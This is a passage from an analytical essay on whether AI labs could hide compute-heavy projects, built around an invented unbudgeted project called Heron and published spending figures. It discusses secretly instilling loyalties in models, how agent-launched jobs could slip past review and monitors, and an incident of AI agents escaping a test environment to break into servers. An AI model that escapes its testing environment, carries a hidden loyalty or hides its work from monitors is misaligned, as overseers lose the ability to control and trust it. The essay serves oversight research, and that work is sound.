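| Idle, under test or under repair | 500 | 300 | −200 |
| Total | 7,200 | 7,000 | −200 |

Safety research received 40 percent of its compute budget, but the table doesn't show whether Heron took the rest. Serving customers also went over budget, by 200,000 GPU-hours, and chips are interchangeable. The safety team may have lost its compute to a busy month for the product, while Heron used machines that would otherwise have been idle.

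Heron is in the logs but not in the budget, and it used the equivalent of 278 chips running all month. A reviewer would first look for an approved request for extra compute, which may show that Heron is a product prototype or an experiment started mid-quarter. If there is no approval, and neither the account holder nor the head of research can say what Heron is, its compute use is unexplained.

The last gap, 200,000 GPU-hours that the lab paid for but that appear in no log, shows up only when someone compares the logs with the bill. The supplier may have started charging before the lab connected the machines to its scheduler, or somebody may have run jobs directly on them, as OpenAI did with its largest jobs in 2018. Hardware monitoring could help tell these apart, since chips training a model draw far more power than idle ones. Anyone with enough access to bypass the scheduler might also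 be able to turn off the monitoring, but then the missing data would need explaining.

The unlogged compute is 2.8 percent of the bill. An accountant might reasonably write off a difference of that size, but at a lab with a million chips, it would be about 28,000 chips.

Mislabelled use wouldn't be visible in the table. If an engineer used 150,000 of the GPU-hours under "research experiments" to give the next model a secret loyalty, and labelled the jobs "data filtering", the budget, the logs and the bill would still contain the same numbers.

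## What do published figures show about where compute goes?

Outsiders can't see a lab's logs, bills or budgets, so they have to estimate where its compute goes from leaked investor documents, share filings and the few figures that labs choose to publish. The most detailed estimate covers OpenAI in 2024.

### OpenAI in 2024

Epoch AI started from documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024 and that journalists later saw. The documents put OpenAI's spending for the year at $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on what the company called research. OpenAI had amortised the research cost, spreading it over several years and counting only part of it in 2024. Press reports gave the period only as "multiple years", so Epoch AI guessed two and doubled the $1 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research, so Epoch AI added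 them together. That gives $5 billion of research compute in the broad sense, out of a total of nearly $7 billion.

Epoch AI then estimated how much of the $5 billion went to final training runs. It counted the models that OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025, since a lab usually pays for a model some months before the public sees it. For GPT-4.5, it estimated the size of the computing cluster partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. It estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. A run with 60,000 chips for 120 days at $2 an hour would have cost about $346 million. For GPT-4o, the Sora video model and the rest, Epoch AI estimated the number of arithmetic operations used in training and converted it into a cost. The final runs cost about $500 million in total,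 a tenth of research compute.

Some of these inputs are little better than guesses. The range for Sora spans a factor of 100, and the investor documents contained projections for the last quarter of 2024. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. At the top of all three ranges, GPT-4.5 would have cost $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of research compute. If OpenAI spread its research costs over three years instead of two, research compute rises to $6 billion and the final runs' share falls to about 8 percent.

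Outsiders can't say how OpenAI divided the other $4.5 billion or so among small-scale experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models it never released.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

OpenAI in 2024 might have been unusual. Two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used these disclosures to repeat the estimate for Epoch AI. They worked out the cost of each final run with this formula:

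cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. Denain and Wu assumed 15 to 35 percent for the main stage of training. The H800, a version of the H100, has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At 25 percent utilisation, training a model that needs 10²⁵ operations takes about 11 million GPU-hours on H800s, which costs about $22 million at $2 an hour.

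Final training runs accounted for 22.6 percent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI. The two Chinese companies are much smaller than OpenAI. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in the period studied, and Z.ai spent $216 million.

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to 12.2 percent. That is probably too low, because Denain and Wu could exclude Hailuo's final runs but not the experiments that led up to them.

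These are shares of spending, and the shares of computation probably differ. Chips sit idle more during experiments, when jobs fail or people stop to debug them, than during a carefully planned final run. If final runs used their chips twice as efficiently as everything else, 10 percent of the spending would go to runs that performed about 18 percent of the operations.

A standard ratio would help anyone watching for hidden work, because a lab with far more unexplained experimentation than its peers would stand out. But Denain and Wu had reason to expect the ratio to vary, since a company that is behind can copy what works and skip many experiments, so its final runs should take a larger share of compute. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. With data from only three companies and wide error bars on each, nobody can say yet what a normal ratio is.

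### Larger totals

OpenAI spent about $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI, and Brockman testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. The final 2026 figure may differ, because *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (The Information, 2026) reports that spending sped up sharply in the second half of the year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). It spent less than that in the first half of the year, and only $433 million in all of 2023.

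The table shows research and inference spending where somebody has published or estimated both. The last column is the research share of the two combined.

| Company and period | Research compute | Inference compute | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
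| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The 2025 figures for OpenAI divide the $16 billion total in half, based on Epoch AI's finding that the company's compute was split roughly evenly. The figures for Anthropic and the two Chinese companies come from a separate Epoch AI breakdown, which for Anthropic relied on The Information's reporting of the company's own projections from late 2025. Epoch AI deduced the $2.7 billion for inference from Anthropic's expected revenue of $4.5 billion and gross margin of 40 percent, assigning the other 60 percent of revenue to inference.

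Even figures taken from public filings don't always agree. The table lists $142 million for MiniMax over three quarters, while Denain and Wu report $141 million over four quarters ending in the same month. The two figures must measure slightly different things.

OpenAI's research spending rose from about $5 billion to $8 billion in a single year, but research fell from about three quarters of its compute spending to a half because inference grew faster. The smaller share alone therefore doesn't show that the company was neglecting research.

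### What companies disclose themselves

Anthropic's share filing of October 2026 breaks compute down by purpose, but only broadly. Downing's finding that most of the company's compute spending went to research and development comes from this filing. It is better evidence than a leak, since a company can face legal penalties for false statements in such a filing. But the published accounts of the filing don't divide research and development any further, for example into safety and everything else.

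The figures for future spending are even less informative about purpose, because a contract for chips doesn't commit a company to any particular use of them. Forlini reports from the filing that Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its commitments at roughly $800 billion. The two figures may cover different contracts.

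OpenAI has not published comparable accounts, but the press has reported some of its audited figures. The company spent $34 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). About $19 billion of this went to research and development, and nearly $6 billion to sales, marketing and other costs, according to *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026) by 财联社, a Chinese financial news service. If about $8 billion of the $19 billion was compute, the other $11 billion went to researchers' pay and other research costs, but a reader couldn't work out that split from the accounts alone.

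OpenAI has also disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, it is the only frontier lab to have directly disclosed its capacity over time. Electrical capacity is a good measure of how much compute a lab has, but it doesn't show how the lab uses that compute.

Outsiders don't even know Google DeepMind's total compute. According to Epoch AI, Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes chips rented to other companies and chips that run Google's own Gemini models for business customers. Google DeepMind shares the other half with systems such as those that recommend videos and adverts. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepMind at the end of 2025 therefore ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The total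 for Meta's lab is uncertain for the same reason, because Meta also uses its chips to select what people see on Instagram.

### One week at Anthropic

The only published figure for safety's share of a leading lab's research compute comes from Anthropic. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well Anthropic oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work took about 6 percent of Anthropic's AI research compute from 13 to 20 July. AI-driven research, in which AI systems do much of the work, took about 12 percent.

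The two categories can overlap, since an AI agent can do safety research. The second figure is also unclear, because a Korean summary by Park (2026), *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, seems to treat the 12 percent as safety's share of the compute used for AI-led research. That would be a very different finding, with safety's share twice as large in AI-led research as in Anthropic's research overall. EconoTimes's version is probably right, since it is stated more explicitly.

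Anthropic seems to have used a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to decide which work counted as safety. Park writes that to check the result, an outsider would need the category definitions and a chance to rerun the classifier on a random sample of the work. Both matter a good deal when the category is small. If safety took 6 percent of research compute, and the classifier found all of it but also mislabeled 3 percent of the other work as safety, the measured share would be almost 9 percent, about one and a half times the true figure. The definitions are a problem too, because the line between safety research and work that makes models more capable is fuzzy, as Westover and Sheffield (2026) acknowledge in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*

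According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic measured AI's part in its research by drawing about 15,000 research tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July. It sorted them into a tree of 542 task types. Anthropic's model, Claude, then investigated how people did each type of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation. On this measure, Claude led 26 percent of the research work in August. This is consistent with 12 percent of compute in July, because a task that Claude leads may need very little compute.

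The 6 percent is a share of research compute, which excludes the compute Anthropic used to serve customers. If research took 60 percent of Anthropic's compute that week, as it did in Epoch AI's figures for 2025, safety work took about 3.6 percent of its total compute. This isn't directly comparable to the 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute that its superalignment team reportedly received, because that figure covers one team, while Anthropic's covers safety work in general, under Anthropic's own definition.

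A low share of compute doesn't necessarily mean a low priority. According to IT之家, Anthropic pointed out that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't measure the company's total effort on safety. A team that studies an existing model might need only a small fraction of the chips that a training run needs.

One week is also a very short period. Suppose Anthropic uses 100 units of research compute in a week, and safety gets 6 of them. If a large training run then ends and total use falls to 60, safety's share rises to 10 percent even though the safety teams get no more compute. The share for AI-driven research could go out of date even faster. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling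 about every month. If Anthropic's use grew at a similar rate, a figure from July would have been badly out of date by the time Anthropic published it in September.

A series of such weeks would be far more useful, especially if someone outside the company picked them, because a lab that knows which week will count can schedule its safety jobs for it. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor measurements like these, which could help if the evaluators can choose the dates.

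### Why a shortfall or a secret project would stay hidden

Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 covers the superalignment team's last months, but it does not show that the team lacked compute it had been promised. If OpenAI had raised the team's share of its compute from 2 percent to 20 percent by taking chips from other researchers, research compute would still have come to $5 billion. To detect the shortfall, an outsider would need a figure for the team or purpose that was promised the compute, and OpenAI has never published one.

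A concealed project would be even harder to find, partly because of how outsiders estimate compute use. Epoch AI identifies final training runs from the models a company has released or announced, and treats the rest of research compute as experiments and other development work. Compute used to train a secret model would therefore be counted in the remainder, however large the run. At OpenAI in 2024, the remainder was about 90 percent of research compute.

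The uncertainty in the totals is also large compared with the size of a project. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate changes by $1 billion for each extra year in its guess about amortisation. One percent of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026 is $500 million, about the combined cost of the final runs of all the models in Epoch AI's 2024 estimate.

A project big enough to change the total might still go unnoticed, because the totals keep changing for other reasons. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that its long-run compute spending would be around $600 billion, and by July it was showing them a figure of $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). A forecast that can grow by about $256 billion in five months gives outsiders no stable baseline for spotting a few billion dollars of unexplained use.

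## How much of this can employees see?

Employees are better placed than outsiders to notice a hidden project, because they work with the logs, bills and budgets that outsiders have to guess at. But hardly anyone needs all three for their job. At the invented lab with 10,000 chips, a project called Heron used 200,000 GPU-hours in a month with no budget. Several kinds of employee could have come across it, each with different information about it.

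No leading lab seems to have published rules on who may see which records. Kahn's sources described what one research team at OpenAI could see, and Anthropic's job adverts describe the duties of some finance and capacity staff. For the other roles, outsiders have to infer access from the work people do.

### Who could notice Heron

The table gives a rough idea of how well people in each role could say how much compute a job used, whose job it was and what it was for.

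| Role | How much? | Whose? | What for? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Her own jobs, perhaps the whole queue | Teammates, perhaps other account names | Her own team's work | Inferred |
| Team lead | The team's budget and use | Team members | The team's work | Budget documented at OpenAI, rest inferred |
| Cluster engineer | Almost everything on the cluster | Account names | Only by opening job files | Inferred |
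| Finance employee | The bill and broad categories | Departments | Whatever the department says | Duties documented, access inferred |
| Security engineer | Little | Who has access to what | Only during an investigation | Mostly inferred |
| Executive | Whatever she asks for | Whoever she asks about | Whatever subordinates report | Authority documented, knowledge inferred |

A researcher knows her own jobs and usually her teammates'. She may also be able to see everyone else's, because Slurm, a common scheduler, lets any user list all the jobs on a cluster unless an administrator turns this off. She might notice Heron's account name and the few hundred chips it occupied while checking why her own job hadn't started. But she wouldn't know that Heron had no budget, so it would look like any other team's work.

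What research teams can see is the best documented. The superalignment team knew its own budget, but nothing in Kahn's account suggests that anyone showed it what others received. The safety lead at Heron's lab would likewise see only her own team's shortfall. Even senior employees may not see that much. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever had no access to his own team's work after November 2023, although he hadn't formally left OpenAI.

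Cluster engineers, who keep the machines running, probably have the fullest view of how much compute each job uses. They can read the scheduler's log and the hardware monitoring, so they could see Heron's account, chips and hours from the first day. But engineers usually look closely at a job because it has crashed or is slowing others down, so they would have no reason to examine a project that ran smoothly. They are also the most likely to notice machines running outside the scheduler, so anyone planning this would probably need an engineer's help.

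The capacity engineer in Anthropic's job advert is supposed to ask questions, but would learn of Heron only if somebody requested extra compute for it.

A finance employee would see Heron as $500,000 of spending, at $2.50 per GPU-hour, or might not see it at all if she works with broad categories. The lab budgeted 3.7 million GPU-hours for research and development, which covers training, experiments and safety research, and used 3.5 million, including Heron. The safety team's shortfall of 300,000 GPU-hours more than offsets Heron. Research and development is therefore $500,000 under budget, so nobody has to explain any overspending.

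Security engineers look for intruders and for information leaving the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, mentions outsiders who break into a lab's systems and run hidden jobs. A security engineer who found Heron running under a stolen account would presumably act. If an executive had authorised it, nothing would look wrong to her. She might also manage file permissions, and could then name everyone on Heron without knowing what it does.

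Executives set the large compute allocations, so one of them could demand an explanation of Heron. But that executive would be relying on subordinates, who might not know what Heron was for or might give it an innocent label. An executive who had ordered Heron would know exactly what it was for, but might have a reason not to say.

### Tents

Labs hide some projects from most of their own staff for ordinary reasons. Under this practice, called compartmentalisation, only named people may know about a project or open its files. OpenAI's version is known as "information tenting", and employees can work only on projects they have specific clearance for. According to The Decoder, only colleagues with access could discuss OpenAI's o1 model while it was being developed under the code name Strawberry. Design & Reuse, an industry news site, adds that staff had to confirm that a colleague was in the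 same tent, and that OpenAI told them not to talk about Strawberry in open offices unless they were sure.

City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that the system separates even senior people from one another and has frustrated some teams. These articles probably aren't independent, because they seem to go back to a July 2025 Financial Times report, which cited several unnamed people close to OpenAI, as SiliconANGLE (2025) noted. SiliconANGLE also gave a commercial motive, reporting that OpenAI sped up its security measures after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model it had allegedly trained on ChatGPT's output.

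Tenting makes a concealed project easier to run, even though labs adopt it for good reasons. An engineer who asked what Heron was and got no answer would be surprised at a lab with no secrets between teams, but at a lab with many tents she would assume it was the next product and stop asking.

Restricting who knows about a project doesn't hide the chips it uses, because the jobs still have to run somewhere. But City AM reported that OpenAI develops sensitive projects in isolated, offline environments. If such a project has its own machines, most cluster engineers might know only that a block of chips had left the shared pool.

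A lab could limit access to a model it uses only internally to very few people. Stix and colleagues describe models open to the whole company, to selected teams, or to a few individuals such as the leadership. The smallest group could be the chief executive and other top executives but not the board, or the chief executive alone. Stix and colleagues argue that limiting access to selected teams reduces some risks but may also weaken accountability. They expect little or no meaningful oversight when only a few leaders have access and confidentiality agreements are strict.

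These are possibilities, and Stix and colleagues stress that little is public about what labs do. They found only a few cases of models that stayed inside a company for long. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and finished its Voice Engine speech model in late 2022 but didn't make it public until early 2024. OpenAI used Voice Engine for safety research in the meantime, and Stix and colleagues commend its caution. It would also have been hard for a chief executive to keep sole access to a model in those years, because labs then needed engineers to load it onto chips and repair it when it failed.

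A well-known model can have versions that few employees know about. Stix and colleagues note that some labs appear to let staff fine-tune base models (train them further on chosen data) and that the resulting versions can be hard to track. Employees may reuse a colleague's version without checking it properly. If someone had given that version a secret loyalty, reusing it could spread the loyalty.

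### When AI agents launch the jobs

When a person submits a job, at least one human knows why it is running. That is less often the case as AI systems take over more research. Anthropic's Claude was already leading about a quarter of the company's research work by August 2026. Stix and colleagues expected AI systems that help develop their successors to get large amounts of compute for that work. They also warned that such systems could write code faster than people can comfortably review it. The systems could also submit jobs faster than people can comfortably review them.

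Meta's research clusters, with 24,000 chips, received about 11,600 jobs a day when people submitted most of them. Spending one minute reviewing each job would take 193 hours a day, or about 24 full-time reviewers. If agents submitted ten times as many jobs to the same chips, this would take about 240 reviewers. The average job would also shrink from about 40 GPU-hours to 4, so a project the size of Heron could run as 50,000 jobs of unremarkable size.

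Splitting the work into many jobs doesn't hide the total, because anyone who adds up GPU-hours by account will still find 200,000 under Heron's. But the sum is useful only if each account belongs to somebody. If several hundred agents share an account, the log no longer records who wanted the work done. And if a researcher asks an agent for better training data, and that agent directs other agents that launch their own jobs, the researcher may not know what a particular job was for. Compute that nobody can explain would then be common, and so a much weaker reason for suspicion.

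Labs can use AI to watch the agents. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it closely monitors the models it uses internally. Its automated systems follow the models' reasoning and tool use, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. When these systems raise an alert, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that it is false, or the process stops. So people probably look mostly at what the software has flagged.

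METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in October 2026 that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when METR's testing began. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score.) OpenAI says it now monitors these runs for its most capable models.

Better monitoring of this kind may not help much against a concealed project. It is mainly meant to catch models that misbehave, and an agent is following instructions if an executive tells it to give the next model a secret loyalty. The monitor would raise an alert only if its designers' rules called for one, and any response would depend on who received it.

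Agents could also reduce the number of people a project needs, which is the premise of Forethought's worry about coups. Stix and colleagues consider AI workers that replace entire teams, and models whose only users are other AI systems. If Heron needs a dozen researchers and engineers today, it might need one or two with enough capable agents.

### The October 2026 dismissals

Employees' knowledge helps a board or the public only if somebody passes it on. OpenAI staff have raised other kinds of concerns internally that outsiders didn't hear about for a long time. Some questioned the company's security practices before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026).

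A more serious case involved OpenAI, which revealed in July 2026 that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Months earlier, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, took this from a letter by members of Congress that cited the New York Times.

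In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who also co-authored the Apollo Research report. OpenAI reportedly began its investigation after The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a confidential design that improved a forthcoming model but made its reasoning harder to read. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which drew on the Wall Street Journal, security staff met the researchers in September and requested access first to their own phones and then to their conversations on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing design details to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with him.

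OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

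In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of the leak and say that the article damaged their work on keeping models readable. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face incident, and he wrote on X that OpenAI had fired him for how he communicated with METR. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

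Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had been given access for recruiting and asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT didn't. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. If this is right, compartments sometimes fail through carelessness, and a junior employee could discover a secret that way. But a conscientious employee may first tell the executive whose secret it is.

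Outsiders can't tell which account is right while OpenAI withholds its reasons, and neither side has said that the dispute involved compute. The dispute still affects anyone who might report a strange compute job. A cluster engineer who wanted an outside expert's opinion on Heron would have to describe confidential work to them. Korbak and colleagues say that staff no longer know what is allowed, and they ask OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety groups. On OpenAI's account, the policies were already clear and the engineer should follow them, but a concern raised through official channels may reach the executives who approved Heron.

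On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They requested an answer by 13 November, but Constantin's article doesn't include one.

The dismissals haven't stopped everyone from talking. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published less than two months later, draws on more than two dozen sources who spoke about models the two companies had not released. Korbak and colleagues also mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on pacing AI development. Signing carries less risk than disclosing a job log, though, because it doesn't reveal anything confidential.

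### Too contested to hide, or too divided to see?

Some people would argue that nobody could hide a large project at a lab where every team is short of chips, because the teams that lost compute would complain. Past leaks support this. Details of Astra's design came out before its release, and even OpenAI's secrecy rules became public because insiders described them to a newspaper.

This argument is strongest when one team bears the whole loss, as superalignment did. If Heron's compute came evenly from every team, each would lose less than 3 percent, which is probably smaller than the normal month-to-month variation. The record of leaks is also a biased sample, because nobody can count the secrets that never leaked. The Astra design came from a large company effort, so many people must have known about it.

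Labs can divide knowledge of their compute among employees, but not completely. Tenting and the superalignment team's inability to say who had its missing compute support the view that nobody sees the whole. But whoever runs the scheduler can see the total for each account, and isolated machines still need power, repairs and an inventory entry.

The two views are compatible. A large job is hard to hide because teams compete for chips and staff have to run the cluster, but a lab can easily hide the job's purpose by compartmentalizing information. Employees at a leading lab would therefore probably notice a project much larger than Heron within a few months, but most of them would assume it was a legitimate secret.

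Whether Heron's purpose comes out depends heavily on how many people know it. Suppose that 50 people know, and that each has an independent 5 percent chance of telling an outsider within a year. The chance that at least one tells is about 92 percent. With five people, it is 23 percent. If fear of dismissal halves each person's chance of speaking, the figures fall to 72 percent and 12 percent. With these numbers, cutting the group from 50 to five therefore protects the secret more than frightening all 50 does. The real chance for five people may be even lower, because a leader would choose them for their loyalty.

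Employees who don't know a job's purpose could still work out that something is wrong. At Heron's lab, a cluster engineer could find the job, a finance employee could check that it has no budget, and a security engineer could list the people with access to it. Together they would know enough to ask the head of research for an explanation. But sharing what they found isn't part of anyone's job, and at a lab with tents they might need clearance to discuss it.

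## How much compute would a concealed project need, and would it stand out?

Heron, the unexplained project at the invented lab, used the equivalent of 278 of the lab's 10,000 chips, or nearly 3 percent. At a lab that spends $50 billion a year on compute, as OpenAI planned to do in 2026, 278 chips would be about 0.01 percent. Whether compute records could expose a concealed project at a lab that large depends mostly on how much more compute the project would need than Heron did. Some projects that people worry about would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, while others would cost less than a senior engineer's salary.

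### From tokens to GPU-hours

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. For each token that it reads or writes, the chip does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or two operations. In training, the chip also has to work backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. This gives two rules of thumb:

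training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

inference operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

GPU-hours equal the number of operations divided by how many a chip performs in an hour, which is its peak hourly rate times its utilisation. Denain and Wu's cost formula uses the same calculation.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those active parameters count. The rules ignore the extra compute needed to relate each token to a long preceding text, so they somewhat underestimate the compute used by agents that read a lot.

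The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model, released in December 2024, to test the training rule. V3 uses about 37 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek's H800 chips each peak at 989 trillion operations per second. Training would therefore take 2.6 million GPU-hours at 35 percent utilisation, the top of Denain and Wu's range, and 6.2 million at 15 percent, the bottom.

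The true figure was close to the lower answer. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* cites DeepSeek's technical report, in which 2,048 chips took 3.7 days to train on each trillion tokens. Over the full pretraining run, this comes to about 2.66 million GPU-hours, or $5.3 million at $2 an hour. DeepSeek did part of the arithmetic in a faster 8-bit format, which probably helps explain why its chips reached such a high share of their peak 16-bit speed.

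The leading labs don't publish the sizes of their models, so suppose that a lab runs inference on a model with 100 billion active parameters. Each token takes 200 billion operations. Utilisation is usually much lower than in training, because a chip generating text spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory. For reinforcement learning, which involves a lot of inference, Denain and Wu give utilisation figures of 5 to 20 percent in one part of their article and 1 to 10 percent in another.

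At 10 percent utilisation, an H100 would produce about 490 tokens a second. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second without a break would need a tenth of a chip, so 1,000 such agents would need about 100 chips and cost $1.8 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. At 1 percent utilisation, they would need about 1,000 chips and cost about $18 million a year.

### Giving an existing model a secret loyalty

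In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave small open models a secret loyalty to test ways of finding it. They fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion parameters on about 60,000 conversations. The models covertly favoured one politician in narrow circumstances and otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants. The largest model showed the loyalty in 70 percent of test conversations that matched those circumstances. Even if each training conversation ran to 10,000 tokens, that model's run would take under 200 GPU-hours by the training rule and cost less than $400.

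The kind of loyalty that Forethought fears would be harder to produce than the experimental one, which was narrow and appeared less reliably when an automated auditor wrote the conversations. The experimental loyalty also took far more examples to instil than a fixed response to a fixed phrase, which suggests that more flexible behaviour needs more training. Instilling a loyalty that adapted to new situations in a frontier model might take a long period of reinforcement learning and many failed attempts.

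DeepSeek's R1 gives a rough idea of what a more thorough alteration costs. DeepSeek trained its V3 model further, mostly with reinforcement learning, to make it much better at mathematics and coding. In September 2025 the company put the cost at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* reports that the training ran for 80 hours on 512 H800 GPUs. That is about 41,000 GPU-hours, or about $82,000 at $2 an hour, so the $294,000 presumably includes other runs.

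TechSpot also notes that industry experts doubted the figures. But even if the true cost were ten times as high, it would be only about $3 million. Instilling a narrow loyalty would change a model far less broadly than R1's training did, but today's frontier models are probably larger and cost more to train. About $1 million, or 500,000 GPU-hours, seems a reasonable round figure for altering a frontier model. It could easily be several times too high or too low, but an error of that size would hardly affect the comparison with a lab's total compute.

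### A hidden workforce of AI agents

Nobody has published a cost for a hidden workforce of AI agents, and its size would depend on the task. As an illustration, 10,000 H100s running all year would use 87.6 million GPU-hours and cost $175 million at $2 per GPU-hour. With the model from the inference example, they could run about 100,000 agents around the clock at 10 percent utilisation, or 10,000 at 1 percent.

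A plan might need far fewer chips. A few hundred agents working on political strategy or hacking would need between a few dozen and a few hundred chips, roughly Heron's size. At a lab where employees already use large numbers of coding agents, the compute used by these agents would look unremarkable.

Forethought estimated in 2025 that AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of human-level AI systems by 2030, if those systems used computation as efficiently as the human brain. At a company able to run a billion copies, 0.35 percent of its compute would support 3.5 million of them. A fixed percentage of a lab's compute therefore becomes more useful to a plotter as models improve and the lab's total compute grows. Accounting that is accurate enough today might not be accurate enough in 2030, even if its percentage error stays the same.

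### Secret research on better methods

Spending by small AI companies gives a rough idea of what a separate research programme costs. MiniMax spent $141 million on a year of research compute and Z.ai spent $216 million, including final training runs as well as experiments.

A concealed team inside a leading lab could skip many experiments, as companies behind the frontier can, because it could start from the lab's own unpublished results. But to get well ahead of its colleagues, it would have to run experiments that nobody had run before, and these could cost much more. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research compute other than final training runs in 2024. A project of that size would take up 9 percent of a $50 billion budget, and the lab's other researchers would very likely notice it.

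### A secret frontier training run

OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost about $500 million in total, so that is a convenient benchmark for a secret frontier run. At $2 an hour, $500 million buys 250 million GPU-hours.

This estimate may be too low for a model that matches the best of 2026. If a lab spends half of its $50 billion on research, and a tenth of that on final runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, its final runs will cost $2.5 billion in total. A single secret run could then cost from several hundred million dollars to more than a billion. The estimate also covers only the final run, so it assumes the secret project can rely on experiments the lab has already done.

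A concealed project may not need a frontier model. DeepSeek-V3 was among the best open models when it came out, and its main training run cost about $5 million, or 0.01 percent of $50 billion.

### Shares of a $50 billion budget

At $2 per H100-hour, $50 billion buys 25 billion H100-hours, or about 2.85 million H100s running all year. That is a plausible average for OpenAI in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the company had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, and that its compute budget roughly tripled for 2026.

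| Concealed project | Cost | H100-hours | Share of the year's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering an existing model | $1 million | 0.5 million | 0.002% |
| 10,000 chips of AI agents, all year | $175 million | 88 million | 0.35% |
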